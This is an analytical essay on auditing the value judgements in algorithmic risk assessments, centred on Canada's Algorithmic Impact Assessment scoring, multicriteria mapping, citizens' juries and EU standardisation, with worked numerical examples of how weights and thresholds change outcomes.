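Anyone who wants to challenge a value built into a risk process has to find it first, and then find out whether it makes any difference. An audit can help with both. For each step of the process, the auditor asks five questions:

- What choice did someone make here?
- What else could they reasonably have chosen?
- Who made the choice?
- Who bears the result?
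- Would a different choice have changed the decision?

The last question, whether the choice changed the decision, avoids the most argument. Suppose the hospital tolerates at most one serious misranking in 10,000 patients. The triage tool fails whether or not the doctors count the doubtful cases as errors, so nobody needs to settle how to count them. If the limit is one in 1,000, the tool passes overall but fails for patients over 80. The board's choice to look only at the overall rate is then worth debating, because it decided the purchase and the over-80s bear the result.

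The audit also depends on value judgements, because the auditor decides which alternatives are reasonable. An auditor who never thinks of patients over 80, for example, will not test alternatives that concern them. Changing one choice at a time can also miss two choices that affect the result only when they are changed together.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI frameworks in a similar way, by what each one protects and from which risks, who has to manage those risks, with what methods, and at which point in the system. These questions are useful for exposing a narrow focus. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay finds a similar narrowness in AI governance, which concentrates on models and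 leaves developers and deployers to manage most of the risk. It openly favours measures that prevent actual harm over measures that make one component less hazardous. But its questions apply to whole frameworks, so an auditor would need a quantitative instrument to find out whether a particular weight or cut-off had decided a case.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about someone. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions add points for risk and 41 add points for mitigation. The table shows the maximum risk score in each area and invented scores for software that would grant or refuse a disability benefit without an official's involvement.

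| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 84 |

The department divides the total risk score by the maximum possible score. A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, 26% to 50% at Level II, 51% to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. Mitigation lowers the risk score by 15%, but only if the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points.

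The level determines what the department must do. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must review systems at Levels II to IV. At Levels III and IV a human must also make the final decision, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

The benefit software scores 84 out of 169, or 49.7%. It is at Level II, so it may refuse someone a benefit without a human making the final decision.

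Now change one weight. One question asks how large an impact the decision could have on people's health and well-being. Suppose that its answers earn from one to four points, and that the software has the full four. Someone who thinks health matters more than the drafters did might triple the weight, so that the answer earns 12. The software's score rises by eight to 92, and the maximum rises by eight to 177. The result is 52%, which is Level III, and a human must now make the final decision. The software and the facts about it are the same as before. (Merely doubling the weight would give 50.9%, which lies between the published ranges for the two levels, so the outcome would depend on rounding.)

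Mitigation can return the software to Level II. If the department has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark and its risk score falls from 92 to 78.2. With 61 points, the score isn't reduced and the software stays at Level III. So a single point can determine whether a human has to make the final decision. Giving credit for safeguards makes sense because it encourages departments to adopt them, but a credit that grew gradually would do this without the sudden jump.

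The same audit works on other choices in the questionnaire.

| Step | Choice | An alternative | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming harms | One rating covers equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Rate each separately | A serious loss of privacy would no longer share a rating with the other three |
| Judging likelihood | Rate the impacts a decision "could" have | Rate the impacts it will probably have | Rare but serious errors would score lower |
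| Handling missing answers | Give an unknown answer the lowest score | Give it the highest | Four unknown answers worth one to four points each would add 12 points, or 7% of the maximum |
| Combining scores | Add up all the points | Let one "very high impact" answer set the level | A grave harm could no longer be offset by low scores elsewhere |

The secretariat made all these choices, and the results fall on the people whose applications the software decides. The rule about missing answers is the hardest to defend. A department that has not found out whether its system harms people gets the same score as one that has checked and found little harm. The secretariat may want to stop staff from guessing, but someone who favours precaution would make the opposite rule.

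Because the points are added up, a system with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions would earn 52 points, or 31% of the total, and would need 35 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Someone who believes some rights are inviolable would want a very high impact on rights to be enough by itself.

### An assessment three points from the boundary

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department answered an earlier version of the questionnaire. The department recalculates about 300,000 employment insurance claims a year when new information arrives. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the claims in the last group. The model identified such claims correctly 90% of the time. The department acknowledged that, in the worst case,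 the model would put someone who was owed more money in the "no change" group.

The system scored 30 points. The maximum was then 126, according to an earlier scoring table from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, so the result was 24%, or Level I. Three more points would have raised it to 26%, or Level II, which required a peer review.

Several answers could plausibly have added those points. The department answered that its clients were not "particularly vulnerable", which someone who had just lost a job might dispute. It rated the impact on their economic interests as "little to no impact". It could defend that rating because the model dealt with dormant or terminated claims and officials checked some cases at random. Anyone who asked about their file would also get a recalculation, but people who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask.

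The weights mattered too. The system received four points for using data from several sources and four more for connecting to other IT systems. Its impacts on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment received five points in total, one for each answer of "little to no impact". These weights may suit an IT department worried about security, but a claimant would probably choose different ones.

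The senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for completing its assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Peer reviewers check this assessment, and under the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* they consider whether any discrepancies point to a different level. But Level I systems do not need a peer review, so a department that scores its system too low may avoid the review that would have caught the mistake.

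The questionnaire has improved since. The old version asked what a decision's impacts "will likely be", while the version in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) asks what they "may be". The new version also asks how badly the system could affect people it wrongly overlooks, which covers the claimant who is owed more money. Canada deserves credit for making this kind of audit possible. It publishes the completed assessments and designed the tool as open-source software with the weights attached to the answers, so an outsider can change a weight and run the questionnaire again.

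### Advice with its conditions attached

An audit examines an existing process, but Andrew Stirling, who distinguished risk from uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, wants experts to show their assumptions from the start. He recommends "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable answers and explains which assumptions and values lead to each. For instance, an expert comparing the three designs for a health chatbot would name the best design for each aim, such as the fewest expected deaths or the least severe worst case.

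In *Keep It Complex*, Stirling supports this with 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Many of the studies reported narrow ranges of uncertainty, but their results differed so much that together they gave policymakers no clear ranking. A minister who read only one study would therefore have been far too confident. The main danger of plural advice is that a minister given all 63 could pick whichever suited a decision already made. Conditional advice reduces this danger because the minister has to publicly adopt the study's assumptions along with its answer.

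Experts who give such advice still decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. They can sensibly leave out a crank's view, but they could also leave out a minority view that later turns out to be right.

### Multicriteria mapping

Stirling also helped to develop multicriteria mapping, a structured interview that records how people reach their judgements. Participants all consider the same basic options and may add others. They choose their own criteria and score each option twice on each criterion, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones, and explain their scores. They then weight the criteria, and software adds up the weighted scores.

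Suppose the hospital asks two people to compare the triage tool with hiring another doctor. Both people score each option out of 100 for speed and personal attention, and they agree on the scores.

| Option | Speed | Personal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | 80 to 90 | 20 to 50 |
| Another doctor | 50 to 70 | 80 to 90 |

The manager gives speed 70% of the weight. The tool then scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 on pessimistic assumptions and 78 on optimistic ones, while the doctor scores between 59 and 76. The ranges overlap, so better evidence, such as another trial of the tool, could change the manager's mind. The patients' representative gives speed only 30%. For her, the tool scores between 38 and 62 and the doctor between 71 and 84. She prefers the doctor even on optimistic assumptions about the tool, so another trial would not change her mind.

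Stirling and Sue Mayer tested the method in Britain in the late 1990s (*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, 2001). Twelve people from different sides of the debate over genetically modified crops compared six ways of growing oilseed rape, including organic farming and several ways of managing a modified crop, and ranked them very differently. Official safety reviews mostly assessed whether a particular modified crop was safe, but the participants considered economic, social and ethical effects as well as health and the environment, and compared the modified crop with other kinds of farming. The exercise was useful for finding out why people disagreed, but with 12 chosen participants it could not measure how common each view was.

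The method's own values are most visible in the weighted sum, which lets a good score on speed make up for a bad one on personal attention. People who reject such trade-offs can rule out an option on principle, but they have to say so separately. The researchers also choose whom to interview and which basic options everyone must consider.

### Public deliberation

Public deliberation gives ordinary people time and information to form a judgement together. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, spent five days considering how much accuracy to give up for an AI system that can explain its results. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* that the juries favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients, but thought explanations were at least as important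 for recruitment and criminal justice. The results suggest that a single rule about explanations for all uses of AI would suit the public poorly. Britain's data protection regulator helped commission the juries and used their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

The organisers decided beforehand that the jurors should weigh accuracy against explanation, so the juries could refine that trade-off more easily than reject it. The organisers also chose the expert witnesses. Thirty-six people, however carefully selected, cannot represent a country very precisely.

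Open meetings avoid this selection by the organisers but let participants select themselves. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a debate about genetically modified crops. It included more than 600 meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires. Most participants were hostile to the crops, but a separate survey, commissioned by the debate's evaluators, found the general public much more undecided. The following year the government approved one modified maize in principle and rejected other crops, relying mainly on field trials of their effects on wildlife. It is hard to tell how much the debate affected that decision.

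### Ethical disclosure in European standards

The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to spell out many of its requirements, and a company that follows an official standard can presume it complies. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt consider three answers to the question of who should decide what "fairness" means in such a standard.

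Standards bodies could make the ethical decisions themselves, but they are private organisations dominated by technical experts, and few members of the public take part. They could instead write down whatever people already agree on, which has been the usual practice of one major standards body, according to Laux and colleagues. On hard questions there may be little agreement, which would leave the decisions to AI companies. Laux and colleagues therefore propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would specify the minimum tests a company must run and publish, and people closer to the system's use would make the ethical decisions.

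Under such a standard, the triage tool's vendor might have to publish its error rates for each age group, and the hospital and its patients would decide whether the differences were acceptable. The published rates would expose the tool's problem with patients over 80 before anyone bought it. They would also help a public authority that wanted to set a maximum failure rate.

But choosing which tests to make compulsory is also a judgement about what matters. If the standard requires error rates by age but not by income, hospitals will find it easier to argue about differences by age than by income. The proposal also assumes that local people have the expertise to understand the results and the power to act on them. A small clinic with one supplier may read that the tool performs poorly for elderly patients and have no alternative.

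### Do assessments change decisions?

Disclosure works only if someone acts on it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst identifies two aims of requiring impact assessments. They should make companies think about social harm early enough to change a product, and create a record from which regulators and the public can learn.

Selbst doubts that companies will fully achieve the first aim. An impact assessment law has to leave them a lot of discretion, because they know most about their products and nobody knows in advance every harm to look for. But companies want to make money and avoid being sued, so their lawyers and compliance staff will tend to turn a broad duty to consider harm into documents showing that they considered it. This can happen without bad faith, since each employee may be doing their job well. Mulligan and Bamberger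 (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, similarly warn that private management can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make companies look legitimate but do little for the public.

Some signs of this appear in the employment insurance assessment. The department had to explain its ratings for the duration of impacts, rights, and equality and dignity, and each time it answered that the model would reduce the backlog and let officials concentrate on more important cases. That is a reason to want the model, but it does not explain why the model would have little effect on anyone's rights. One form cannot show how departments usually behave, and a government department has different incentives from a company.

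An older comparison suggests that the institution matters as much as the form. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan studied how two US departments, both subject to the same law, assessed the privacy risks of putting radio chips in travel documents. The State Department's assessment was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security took privacy more seriously. The paper attributes much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise, some independence and support from outside the department. The comparison covers only two departments, but it fits Selbst's argument, because a company with nobody in such a role would have little to counteract its other incentives.

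Selbst is more hopeful about the second aim, and evidence from Canada offers some support. For a report republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand systems that affect clients' cases. A lawyer can still learn from a poor assessment that a system exists and what it is for.

Omissions from the record are harder to find. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared Canada's assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment described procedures, safeguards and limited impacts. The applicants were using one another's cases to work out how officials decided, and suffered from long waits and uncertainty that the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit are not typical of all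 applicants, and their posts cannot show whether the software caused a delay. But the posts do show that waiting should be listed as a possible harm, which supports the view of Metcalf and colleagues that affected people should help define impacts.

The broadest evidence on public participation comes from environmental policy, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Thomas Beierle examined 239 published cases for *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002). In most of them, he found evidence that participants had improved the decision or contributed new information or ideas, and more intensive processes tended to do better. This counts against the fear that the public only hinders experts. But successful cases may be more likely to be published, and the researchers had to judge what counted as an improvement.

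### Objections

Audits and consultations take time, and delay can harm people. If the triage tool would prevent 15 serious errors a year, delaying it six months for a review that changes nothing would allow seven or eight of them to happen. The hospital can shorten the review by first checking which choices could change its decision and examining only those. It could also start using the tool for younger adults while it investigates the errors among the over-80s. But the review needs a deadline, because an opponent of the tool could keep proposing new alternatives to test.

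Participation is also expensive. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, conclude that meaningful engagement requires "significant investment in scale and specialist skills". Most of them worked at Google, which can afford this more easily than a small hospital. A rule requiring full deliberation for every product would favour large companies. Patients' groups would need paid time and expert help to take part on equal terms.

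An organisation can also consult people for show. The version of the Canadian questionnaire that the employment department used gave at most two points for consultation, and the department earned one of them by talking to other government offices. The current version offers ten and asks whether the department consulted the people most affected, what concerns they raised and how it dealt with those concerns. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper on rights assessments under the AI Act by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, goes further. It says that organisations should address people's concerns and give reasons for their decisions, and that it must remain possible to refuse deployment. The last condition is a good test of whether a consultation is genuine. If the hospital signed the contract before it met the patients' group, the group can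 influence little beyond the wording of the waiting-room notice.

Organised groups may capture a process that has influence. *GM Nation?* attracted committed opponents, and industry supplied most of the outside participants who informed New Jersey's AI report. Choosing jurors by lot makes capture harder, but it may leave out the small group that bears most of the danger. A jury of 18 people drawn at random from the hospital's region might well include nobody over 80. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but they will then have to defend that choice.

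Finally, tailoring an assessment to local values makes it harder to compare with others. If one hospital gives speed 70% of the weight and another gives it 30%, their scores for the same tool mean different things. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI projects on sustainability and the public interest, discusses comparability as one of the central controversies about its approach. Comparability is the main advantage of a fixed questionnaire like Canada's, where a department cannot choose weights that favour its own system. Hospitals could keep some of this advantage by publishing the same basic measurements, such as errors by age group, and then applying their own weights, though they would still have to agree on what to measure.
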